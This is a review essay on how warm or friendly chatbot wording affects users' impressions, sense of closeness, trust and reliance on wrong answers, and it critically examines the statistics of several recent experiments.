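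Such blurring would be expected if people have one strong impression and little detail. But it is weak evidence for the second prediction, because a halo effect also appears when people judge each other in person. The questionnaire called for a rating of every trait, so the answers could not show which traits people had no opinion about.

Boucher, Honomichl and colleagues (2022), in *Agreeable and Conscientious, but Not Open-Minded*, came closer to measuring a thin impression. They asked users of a digital health programme to rate its chatbot on five broad personality traits, or to indicate when they could not judge. Users were less able to judge its open-mindedness than its other traits, and they rated its open-mindedness and extraversion closer to neutral. The study had no comparison group who rated a human partner, so it cannot show whether impressions of chatbots are thinner or more intense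 than impressions of people.

People who had a strong impression of warmth still did not feel very close to the AI. Kadambi and colleagues measured closeness by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the AI, that overlapped to different degrees. In the group where the AI's warmth and competence varied, closeness averaged 1.68 out of 7 among people assigned to talk about biology or American history, and 2.51 among those assigned to healthy living or relationships. Warmth raised closeness by 0.76 points, 0.60 of which came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth.

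Comparing these topics gives a rough check of the third prediction, since a gushing manner might seem out of place in a history lesson. Trust did not differ reliably between the factual and personal topics, and adding topic to the analysis explained little more of the variation. Greater warmth slightly raised perceived competence, whereas smileys had lowered the perceived competence of human writers.

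Kadambi and colleagues write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating. Their statistical tests give little support to the claim that it seemed less human. If warmth backfired in an incompetent chatbot, its effect should have depended on competence, but they found no significant evidence of this for human-likeness (p = .154) or trust (p = .90). Averaged over all levels of competence, warmth reduced frustration by 0.74 points.

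### Friendly and curt directions

In *Mind the Style* (February 2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues tested chatbot style in a task where friendliness might well have been a nuisance. Participants imagined arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. Of the 470 participants, 155 got directions from a friendly chatbot, 157 from a direct one, and 158 from written instructions with no chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and had to describe the same route.

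The researchers measured whether people picked the right building, how many messages they sent, and how satisfied they were with the conversation. They measured satisfaction with a 19-item questionnaire scored from 19 to 133. The friendly chatbot averaged 101.9 and the direct one 95.9, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Among users of the friendly chatbot, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. The style did not significantly affect how natural or helpful people found the chatbot, or whether they would rather have asked a human.

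The two chatbots differed in more than tone, so the higher success rate with the friendly one may not contradict the prediction that warmth backfires when it does not suit the task. The friendly chatbot had instructions to "patiently reiterate the instructions from the beginning" if the user became confused, and to make sure that the user understood. The direct one had instructions to be curt and not to suggest any clarification. Repeating the route to a lost person is practical help, which could explain the higher success rate even if the friendly wording had no effect.

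Derner and colleagues suggest that encouragement kept people engaged with the task. Their data offer little support for this, because people sent about as many messages to one chatbot as to the other. Successful participants sent 1.83 more messages on average than unsuccessful ones, but this held regardless of style.

People with the written instructions did best. The researchers attribute this to the extra effort of holding a conversation, but how people got the details may also have contributed. Those with the written instructions could read that the right church was the tallest one and that the town hall had a coat of arms. The chatbots could give these details only when asked, so some users may have followed the route to the wrong church without knowing there was something to ask.

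People who often used chatbots were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy. Finding it did not reliably raise satisfaction. Derner and colleagues suspect that frequent users relied too heavily on the chatbot and checked the map less, but they did not measure checking. The chatbots had only correct directions to give, so the experiment could not test whether a friendly manner leads people to accept wrong ones.

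The messages also bear on Walther's account, in which both partners adapt their words. People who talked to the friendly chatbot did not write noticeably more warmly themselves. Their word choice matched the chatbot's in a few respects, most strongly in work-related vocabulary and then in numbers, though the match in numbers may only reflect the task, which involved counting blocks. These exchanges were brief and practical, and longer conversations on personal subjects might go differently.

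### Predictions that remain untested

None of these chatbot experiments varied the number of warmth markers while keeping the rest of the text fixed. Such a test would show whether a single greeting produces most of the effect, as the first smiley did in Glikson and colleagues' pilot, or whether perceived warmth increases with each compliment.

Researchers have also not yet made the comparison needed to test the claim that people form especially intense impressions of chatbots. They would have to give people the same kind of text conversation with a chatbot and with a human, and let them decline to rate traits they could not judge. Adding spoken versions would show whether any difference comes from the medium or the partner.

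Evidence on misplaced markers is also indirect. Kadambi and colleagues changed their chatbot's whole manner. Derner and colleagues changed how much help their chatbot gave and did not ask about its competence. Neither experiment tested emoji separately, although research on human writers gives clearer reason for caution about emoji than about any other marker. Emoji carried almost no weight in LMArena votes, but voters there choose the better reply rather than rate competence.

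Given Glikson's point about acquaintance, someone who uses the same chatbot every day might come to read its emoji as they would a friend's, or might stop noticing them. Testing this would require following the same users over time and separating the effect of the number of messages from that of the number of days, because Walther's time premise does not distinguish the two.

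## Whether people respond to a program as they do to a person

Walther, Hancock and Glikson studied how people judge other people, so their findings apply to chatbots only if readers react to a program's friendly words much as they would to a person's. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people do react this way. Their thesis, known as "computers are social actors", became the usual justification for applying research on human relations to machines.

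### The social actors thesis

According to the thesis, people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers have no feelings. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) summarises Nass and Byron Reeves's evolutionary explanation. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour, and a computer that praises someone's work sets them off. In 2000 Nass and Youngme Moon described the process as mindless, meaning that a familiar cue triggers a habit learned from dealing with people, without the person considering whether the habit suits a machine.

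Mindless habit differs from anthropomorphism when that word means consciously believing that a machine has human qualities. Someone can thank a chatbot out of habit and still say, when asked, that it cannot appreciate the thanks.

Nass's group supported the thesis with experiments, some of which *Talking body* lists. People rated a computer more highly when the researchers called it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to machines. The best-known experiment tested politeness. People tend to answer more kindly when an interviewer asks about his own performance than when somebody else asks, and Nass and colleagues tested whether people would do the same when a computer asked about itself.

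In an experiment by Nass and colleagues, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and praised its own teaching while going over the answers. It had no face or voice and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Ten students then evaluated the computer on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in the next room, and ten on a paper questionnaire. On an index of positive ratings, students who answered on the same machine averaged 5.6, while those who moved next door averaged 4.5. The same-machine group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

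Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. Both groups averaged 5.7 and their answers varied about equally, so the original effect disappeared. Some shrinkage was likely, because the original effect was very large for a study with ten people per group, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

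### Novelty and richer cues

Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers for e-mail and word processing and had rarely seen one that commented on their work. Research on robot tutors shows a similar decline. Children at first learned more from a robot than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank within three weeks.

Deciding which technologies count as novel is difficult. Heyselaar classes a talking navigation system from 2005 as novel, because people reacted to it socially, and a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar, because they did not. But few people in 2003 would have been familiar with chatbots. Without an independent measure of novelty, the novelty explanation can fit almost any result.

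Heyselaar also considers that people may now assume all computers share data. Participants who thought the first machine would see their ratings anyway might have been polite on both. The averages are consistent with this, since 5.7 is close to the 5.6 of the original "polite" group, although scores from two countries and 30 years apart are hard to compare. Paper questionnaires might have helped test this explanation, but Heyselaar left them out because switching from screen to paper could itself affect the answers.

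*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, especially those aged 43 to 51. The paper attributes the difference to familiarity. But people in their forties have had decades to get used to computers, so total experience can't be the whole explanation. The kind of computer a person grew up with may matter more.

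*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that people should still respond to chatbots as they do to a person, because chatbots are an emerging technology and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. If the response comes from novelty, it should fade as people get used to chatbots, but if it comes from the richer cues, daily users might go on responding socially for years.

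*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) proposed extending the thesis to account for experience. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes the extension, people who regularly use social technology can develop separate habits for dealing with it. A regular user might learn that a chatbot compliments nearly every question and skip the compliment, but still type "please". Research on human relations would then be a fair guide to a person's first conversations with a chatbot, but less useful for later ones.

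### Why known machine warmth might count for less

Warranting theory gives a reason to expect a weaker response. Walther and Parks proposed it in 2002 to explain which online information about a person others will believe. According to *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues, 2009), information has more warranting value the more it seems "immune to manipulation by the person to whom it refers". A newspaper photographer's picture of a man is better evidence of his looks than one he chose himself. A job applicant does better to point to her employer's page about her achievements than to her own.

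Walther and colleagues tested the idea with invented Facebook profiles, in which the owner's self-descriptions could conflict with friends' comments. When 125 people judged how attractive the owner was, the friends' comments overrode the self-descriptions. A second experiment, in which 115 people judged how outgoing the owner was, also supported the idea, but other explanations fit the results too, such as the tendency to give negative information extra weight.

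The theory seems to imply that people who know they are reading a chatbot's words will give its warmth less weight, because a chatbot can produce friendly words at will. This is an inference, since Walther and Parks wrote about claims concerning someone's offline life, which a reader could check by meeting that person, and a chatbot has no offline life to check. The theory also fits warmth markers that make a claim about the speaker, such as "I'm so glad you shared that," better than remarks about the user, such as "Amazing question!"

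A person can type a compliment as easily as a program can. A program's warmth should therefore count for less than a person's only if readers think a friendly person has some reason to be friendly to them in particular, while a program treats everyone alike.

Researchers can test this by giving people the same text and changing only whether it is labeled as written by a human or a machine. If social habits were completely automatic, the label would make no difference. A modest effect would fit both theories, since people may respond socially to a program but less strongly than to a person.

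### The same words under different labels

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) ran an early test, which Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. People chatted online about either their feelings about a problem or their plans for the day. The researchers told some that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Every partner was in fact a person, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to emotional messages.

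In Ho's experiment, people who discussed their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than people who discussed their plans. People who believed their partner was a chatbot benefited and disclosed just as much as those who believed it was a person. Ho points out that this assumes a chatbot can reply as well as a person.

*Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the experiment had only 98 participants, so it could have missed a modest label effect. If participants were split evenly between the two labels, the experiment would have detected a difference of 0.25 standard deviations less than a quarter of the time.

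*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 492 students in total. Each student exchanged answers to eight questions with a partner, in a shortened version of a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The exchange looked live, with pauses while the partner supposedly typed, but the researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance. Six people had written one set, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the other after being told in one sentence to invent six students and answer for them. Afterwards the students rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-picture version of the overlapping-circles measure that Kadambi and colleagues used.

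In the first study, everyone believed the partner was human. When the questions were emotional, such as one about a person's most treasured memory, people felt closer to the partner after the AI's answers than after human answers (4.48 against 3.85). For small talk, they felt closer after the human answers (4.33 against 3.82), although this difference could be due to chance. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to human partners, especially on emotional topics.

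To find out why the AI did so well, the researchers counted the words in each answer that referred to the self, to emotions or to other people, and used the total as a measure of self-disclosure. The AI's emotional answers averaged 38.0 on this measure, compared with 32.3 for the human answers. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24), and used slightly more of these words themselves when the AI had written the answers.

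The researchers suggest that people hold back because a stranger might react badly or misuse what they say, a risk a language model doesn't face. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and compared only 12 partners. The AI's answers may also have differed in other ways that readers liked, such as polish or cheerfulness. Counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure, since "My friends make me happy" would score very high but reveals almost nothing.

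The second study used only the emotional questions. It included the 164 participants who had answered them in the first study and 170 new participants who believed the partner was an AI. Half of the new participants read the AI's answers and half read the human ones. Closeness averaged 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label, a significant difference (p = .028). The table's averages for the AI label are approximate and were calculated from the other published averages.

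| Who wrote the answers | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |
| Human | 3.85 | About 3.7 |

The full title of the paper adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and the table seems consistent with this. But the researchers found no significant evidence that the label affected the AI's answers more than the human ones (p = .155). The AI's advantage may shrink when its answers are labelled as AI, or the pattern may be due to chance.

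Participants had also rated closeness near the start, after three warm-up questions about name, home and studies. After that, closeness rose by 1.21 points under the human label and by 1.03 under the AI label, so more than half of the final gap already existed before the first emotional question. If people had discounted each warm or revealing answer because a machine wrote it, the gap should have grown considerably as they read. Instead, they seem to have started out more distant from the AI and then warmed to it almost as fast as to a person.

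Kleinert and colleagues based their main analysis on the final ratings alone, as planned, because the early ratings already reflected attitudes to AI. They attribute the label effect to lower motivation. People wrote shorter answers to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words against 198, and people who wrote more felt closer. But feeling close to a partner may also make people want to write more. The researchers also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but almost half the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

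Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, found no significant effect of labelling a match as an AI rather than a human. Their 307 German and Canadian participants thought they were trying out a matchmaking service. They answered ten personal questions and then read a match's answers to the same questions. ChatGPT had written all the match's answers, but the researchers presented the match to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, closeness averaged 4.11 for the human label and 3.85 for the AI label on a seven-point scale of overlapping circles. Interest in friendship, love or sex with the match differed just as little.

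The statistical test adjusted for how much people liked the answers, but people liked the same answers less when they thought an AI had given them (5.09 against 5.39). If the label makes people like an answer less and they feel less close as a result, the adjustment removes part of the effect the test is meant to measure. The unadjusted difference in closeness is 0.26 points, with a margin of error of about 0.36 points either way, so it could still be due to chance.

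The way participants were excluded may also have exaggerated the advantage of the human label. Szczuka and colleagues recruited 543 people and excluded the 192 who could not correctly say whether their match was a human or an AI. Readers who found a supposedly human profile robotic were probably more likely to fail this check, so those left in the human group may have been the ones who found the text most convincing.

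### Why the results differ

The AI label lowered closeness by about 0.25 standard deviations in Kleinert and colleagues' second study and by about 0.16 in Szczuka and colleagues' unadjusted figures. Only one of these results is statistically significant, but both are consistent with a small label effect, so chance may account for much of the apparent disagreement.

The tasks could also explain some of the difference in results. Kleinert's participants knew from the start whether they would be writing to a human or an AI, so the label could affect how much effort they put in. In the matchmaking study, people had finished their own answers before they learned who the match was, and then only read a profile. If an AI label works partly by making people put less effort into a conversation, it would have less effect in the matchmaking study.

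Ho's participants had a live conversation, and the label made no detectable difference. Their partners could react to what they said, whereas the prepared answers in Kleinert's studies never referred to anything the participant had written. Feeling understood by an attentive partner may outweigh the effect of a label. No experiment has compared prepared and responsive answers under both labels.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Believing that a partner is a machine can make people feel less close to it but more willing to confide in it, because they don't expect it to judge them. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a human. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and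 Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) describes similar findings, but adds that distrust of the technology may cancel this advantage in health care. If distrust offset the reduced fear of judgment, labeling the partner a machine would not change how much people disclosed, even if it affected how they felt about the partner.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a research assistant called Sam and the other as Chatbot D12. Participants wrote and disclosed more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, but they rated Chatbot D12 as slightly friendlier. Most suspected that both were chatbots, so the name and introduction may have prompted a social habit without changing what people believed, much as Nass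 would have expected.

Discounting may be strongest when a machine talks about itself. In an online experiment reported in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (Meng and Dai, 2021), people discussed something stressful with a human or a chatbot. The partner offered emotional support, talked about itself, did both or did neither. Emotional support made the partner seem more supportive, but this effect was larger for a human than for a chatbot. A chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. This fits the warranting inference, since a program's account of its own troubles is easy to produce and hard to believe. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) describes other findings on self-disclosure by machines as mixed, citing both benefits and failures to create intimacy.

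In Kleinert's second study, people who believed they were talking to an AI still read about the name, home and studies of a 25-year-old student, followed by that student's treasured memories. This made the AI label an unusually hard test, because some of the lost closeness may reflect doubts about this invented life. An honest label might reduce closeness less for a general assistant that says "Great question", either because it makes no such claims or because people feel less close to it in the first place.

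A direct test of the discounting prediction would have to vary both the label and the warmth of the wording, and check whether warm wording has less effect under the AI label. *Digital Confessions* (2024) came close. Its 286 participants had a human or chatbot partner who showed either low or high empathy. People considered their disclosures equally intimate whether the partner was a chatbot or a human, but intimacy of disclosure is a different outcome from perceived warmth or closeness.

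The evidence so far is mixed on whether people respond less to warmth from a machine than from a person, and any reduction is far from complete. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI, yet it still seemed much warmer to them when its manner was friendly.

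## Trust, agreement and overreliance on warm chatbots

Friendly wording makes a chatbot seem warmer, even to people who know it is a program, but it does not necessarily lead them to accept its answers. The usual prediction, inferred from the stereotype content model, is that people will accept a friendly chatbot's answers because it also seems slightly more competent. The evidence from chatbots is mixed, partly because researchers measure reliance in different ways.

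### Measures of reliance

| Measure | What researchers count |
|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | How often users choose the chatbot's answer when it is wrong |
| Agreement with right answers | How often users choose the chatbot's answer when it is right |
| Accuracy | How often users' final answers are right, whatever the chatbot said |
| Checking | Whether users open other sources before answering, and how many |
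| Switching | Among users whose first decision went against the advice, the share who change it to match |
| Change in confidence | A user's confidence rating before the advice minus the rating after it |

Agreement with wrong answers is the most direct measure of overreliance. The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, is underreliance.

Agreement overstates reliance, because some people would have given the same answer without help. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let most of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. People who saw the answers agreed with them 80.9% of the time. A comparison group who never saw them gave the same answers 58.4% of the time, so the AI accounts for only about 22 percentage points of the agreement.

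When a question has four options, agreement with a chatbot's wrong answer can rise without lowering accuracy, if the extra people who agree would otherwise have picked another wrong answer. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer picks the right one.

How often people check a chatbot's answers is hard to measure by asking them. In Kim and colleagues' raw data, participants clicked on a linked source for about a third of the questions, but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources. Other researchers avoid the problem by recording which pages people open.

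Measuring switching or change in confidence requires a decision before the advice and another after it. Neither measure requires a right answer, so researchers can use both for matters of opinion. But because the measures don't take into account whether the advice was right, they cannot show overreliance.

### When trust, reliance and harm come apart

Warmth could raise trust without changing reliance. A user who enjoys being told "Amazing question!" might rate the chatbot as more dependable but still look up the answer, or already know it. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave the assistant slightly lower ratings for honesty and lack of bias, but were more likely to follow it.

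Wording can change how much people rely on a system with little effect on what they believe about it. For some participants, Kim and colleagues began half of the AI's answers with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Ratings of the system's ability, honesty and goodwill hardly changed (3.90 and 3.86 out of 5), although people became less willing to use it. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

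Whether reliance does harm depends on how often the system is right. In Kim's study, when the AI was right, people who saw its answers were more accurate than people who did not (88.5% against 77.9%). When it was wrong, they were much less accurate (33.0% against 64.7%). If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate system, seeing its answers would start to improve their overall accuracy once it was right about 75% of the time.

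Users may also prefer a chatbot adviser that gives worse advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people play investors and discuss shares with a chatbot. Those who compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though its advice was worse.

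The two advisers differed in much more than friendliness, although the result is often cited as evidence about warmth. The instructions made the extroverted adviser high in agreeableness and openness and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gave the other the opposite traits. An adviser instructed to be careless may well give worse advice, whatever its tone. The experiment does show that satisfaction and trust are poor guides to the quality of advice, at least for non-experts.

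### A quiz with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

In May 2026 Yazan and colleagues published the quiz experiment that included the mirror-test question. They wanted to know whether people still rely too much on a chatbot when they can easily check its answers. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, along with a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

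The questions were hard to check because sources conflicted. For each one, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. One question was about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access without describing it as a basic right.

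They then estimated how the warm style affected eight outcomes. The coefficients below are in log-odds, so a positive number means the warm style made the outcome more likely.

| Outcome | Effect of warm style | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | +0.72 | .030 |
| Agreement with right answers | +0.66 | .057 |
| Agreement with all answers | +0.47 | .077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
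| Accuracy on all questions | +0.18 | .225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | −0.72 | .388 |
| Opening another AI source | +0.24 | .751 |
| Opening any other website | −0.59 | .502 |

Only agreement with wrong answers passed the usual threshold for significance. To turn its coefficient into percentages, let p be the probability of agreeing with a wrong answer, and let W be 1 for the warm chatbot and 0 for the neutral one. With the model's other predictors at their reference values, the equation is:

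log [ p / (1 − p) ] = −0.60 + 0.72W

This gives a probability of accepting a wrong answer of about 35% for the neutral chatbot and 53% for the warm one, so warmth roughly doubled the odds. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting probability. For example, a person with a 90% chance of accepting the wrong answer would go up only to about 95%.

An effect of that size would matter, but the estimate is imprecise. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.33, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 1.37. With a starting figure of 35%, that interval corresponds to a range of 37% to 68% for the warm chatbot.

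The number of tests is another reason for caution. If warmth had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. These tests overlap, so the true chance is lower. But a p-value of .030 is above the .025 threshold that a Bonferroni correction would set for even two tests. Yazan and colleagues had also predicted that warmth would raise agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, and the closest test of this prediction gave p = .077. In their favour, they predicted the direction in advance, and all three agreement coefficients are positive.

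The researchers emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, but the coefficient for right answers is almost as large (0.66 against 0.72), and they did not report a test of whether the two differ. A simpler reading is that the warm style made people somewhat more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. This would also help explain why overall accuracy did not fall, since the chatbot gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers and extra agreement would help on half the questions and hurt on the other half. A warm chatbot that was wrong more often could substantially lower users' accuracy, while a very accurate one could raise it.

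Another problem is that the statistical model adjusts for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot. These ratings strongly predicted disagreement, but participants gave them after seeing the warm or neutral answer. If an enthusiastic answer makes a question seem easier for the chatbot, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Adjusting for ratings that the tone may have changed can also bias the estimate in either direction.

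The researchers may also have lost some of the people most likely to overrely on the chatbot. They excluded anyone who agreed with it on every question and finished in under five minutes, since such people might not have been paying attention. But a person who trusts chatbots completely would behave the same way. Most people who opened the survey left after the introduction, largely because they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

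### Habits of checking

Friendly wording could also increase overreliance by making people less inclined to check the chatbot's answers. There was no clear evidence of this in the quiz, but it was a weak test because checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a website other than an AI source for all six questions, and 63 never did. Such large differences between people make any effect of tone hard to detect, and the estimate for opening other websites is compatible with a large decrease or a substantial increase.

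People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to message the quiz chatbot, in effect asking it to confirm its own doubtful answer. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the quiz but asked about chatbots in general, so their results do not show whether the warm style made people trust the quiz chatbot more.

Opening more websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI sources was. The researchers suggest that participants settled for one source that agreed with the chatbot, which would explain why searching often failed to correct a mistake. The presence of an AI answer may affect checking more than its tone does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI answers searched the internet for an estimated 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt.

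Only seven of the quiz participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Three saw it as a reason for trust and four as a bad sign, including one who found the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works subconsciously, making people more likely to trust the chatbot when other sources conflict. That is possible, but people often leave things out of a short written answer, and the researchers did not test whether the effect was larger for people who had found conflicting sources.

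### An assistant that argued against experts

The same three researchers got different results in the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

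Participants then questioned an AI assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its four versions were told to use the same counterarguments, but they differed in style (warm or neutral) and in whether they used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided again whether to approve the budget. The researchers counted a fall in confidence in the experts as persuasion, and a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it as reliance.

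| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal analogies | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, personal analogies | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, no personal analogies | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, personal analogies | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The assistant was most persuasive when it used neither warmth nor personal analogies. Warmth alone reduced the shift away from the experts by 7.7 points after adjusting for participants' characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and personal analogies alone had almost the same effect. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither. The researchers suggest that references to a person's hobbies suit a friendly manner but seem odd in a neutral one.

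This pattern needs replication before people rely on it. Warmth made no significant difference to persuasion when averaged over the versions with and without personal analogies (p = .43). The finding therefore depends on the interaction between warmth and personal analogies, which was smaller than the smallest interaction the study had an 80% chance of detecting. Significant results from studies with limited power tend to exaggerate the true effect. Warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for readability.

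The decisions hardly differed by style. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57.0% switched to rejecting it after talking to a warm assistant and 57.1% after talking to a neutral one. These percentages come from adding up the published counts, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

The high rate of switching in every group is more striking. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 changed their minds after a short conversation, while only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it switched to approving it. *Personalized to Persuade* describes this as people deferring to an AI over experts. But participants heard no reply from the experts, and nobody received the same arguments from a person or as plain text, so they may have found the arguments convincing regardless of who made them. Because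 the scenario had no right answer, switching was not necessarily a mistake.

Trust did not explain the results either. Warmth changed average ratings of trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. People who rated the assistant as more honest and unbiased moved further from the experts, while people who felt more comfortable relying on it moved less. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so the ratings may partly reflect the decision.

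### Why the two experiments disagree

*Personalized to Persuade* offers several explanations for why warmth did not increase reliance. One is uncertainty, since quiz participants often found sources that contradicted each other, and a friendly tone might sway people who cannot decide. However, the people judging the flood budget also had conflicting advice and knew nothing about the city beforehand. If uncertainty explains the difference, it must be a particular kind, such as the doubt people feel when they want the right answer and cannot find it.

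A student experiment tentatively supports this idea. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, asked 108 people to judge four moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a boss who was hiding expenses, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then recommended a number 15 or 20 points away from each person's answer, and people could revise their answers. The chatbot spoke warmly, neutrally, or as if it and the user were working through the problem together. The warm version was instructed that being warm did not mean agreeing, which helps separate tone from stance.

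Oleksa measured reliance by weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the recommendation that a person moves:

weight of advice = (D₂ − D₁) / (A − D₁)

D₁ is the first judgement, D₂ is the revised one and A is the advice. Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and moves to 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The chatbot's style had no significant effect overall. Among people with little confidence in their first judgement, those with the warm chatbot moved further towards its advice than those with the neutral one. This fits the uncertainty explanation, but Oleksa found it in an exploratory analysis of part of a small sample. Participants also noticed no meaningful difference between the styles, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a chatbot clearly seems warmer.

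Low stakes may be another reason why tone did not affect decisions about the flood budget, since nobody would suffer if Harborview flooded. But the quiz's stakes were hardly higher, with bonuses of at most 60 pence, so low stakes could more easily explain why both experiments differ from real life than why they differ from each other.

Emoji may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, as smileys did for human writers in Glikson and colleagues' research. A city budget might call for more seriousness than a general-knowledge quiz. But formality made no difference in the larger replication of that research, and the warm quiz chatbot also used emoji. The flood experiment could not test this explanation because participants did not rate the assistant's ability. Its "competent trust" scale measured whether they thought the assistant was unbiased and honest and had integrity.

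The neutral chatbots may also have been so warm already that extra friendliness added little. This could help explain why effects were small or absent, but not any difference between the two experiments' results, because their neutral chatbots were similar.

The chatbots' roles differed more clearly. The quiz chatbot answered a factual question and seemed to have no reason to mislead anyone. The flood assistant argued for one side, and praise from an advocate can look like a sales technique. *Personalized to Persuade* mentions this possibility but did not ask participants whether they suspected it. The outcomes also differed, and liking the assistant might make a person more willing to accept its facts without making the experts seem less reliable.

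Chance may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. The quiz result is compatible with warmth raising agreement with wrong answers by as little as 2 points, and the flood result with warmth raising the rate of switching by up to about 11 points. A small increase in reliance would be consistent with both, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because accepting a wrong fact is different from changing a decision. Testing for a small increase would require far more participants than either experiment had, and a prediction written down in advance about when the effect should appear.

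### Polite openings and stated confidence

Earlier work seemed to show that a single polite phrase had a much larger effect. In the published version of *REL-A.I* (2025), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues report nine studies with 450 participants. They conclude that openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a language model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more.

Details in an earlier version of *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) suggest a more modest effect. Fifty people played a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, they saw only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I believe it's", and chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. The agents expressed the same levels of confidence, but one began half of its replies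 with a greeting.

On average, greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33%, competence by 8% and reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance the most, by 2.9%. The effect of "I'm here to help." was too small to distinguish from chance.

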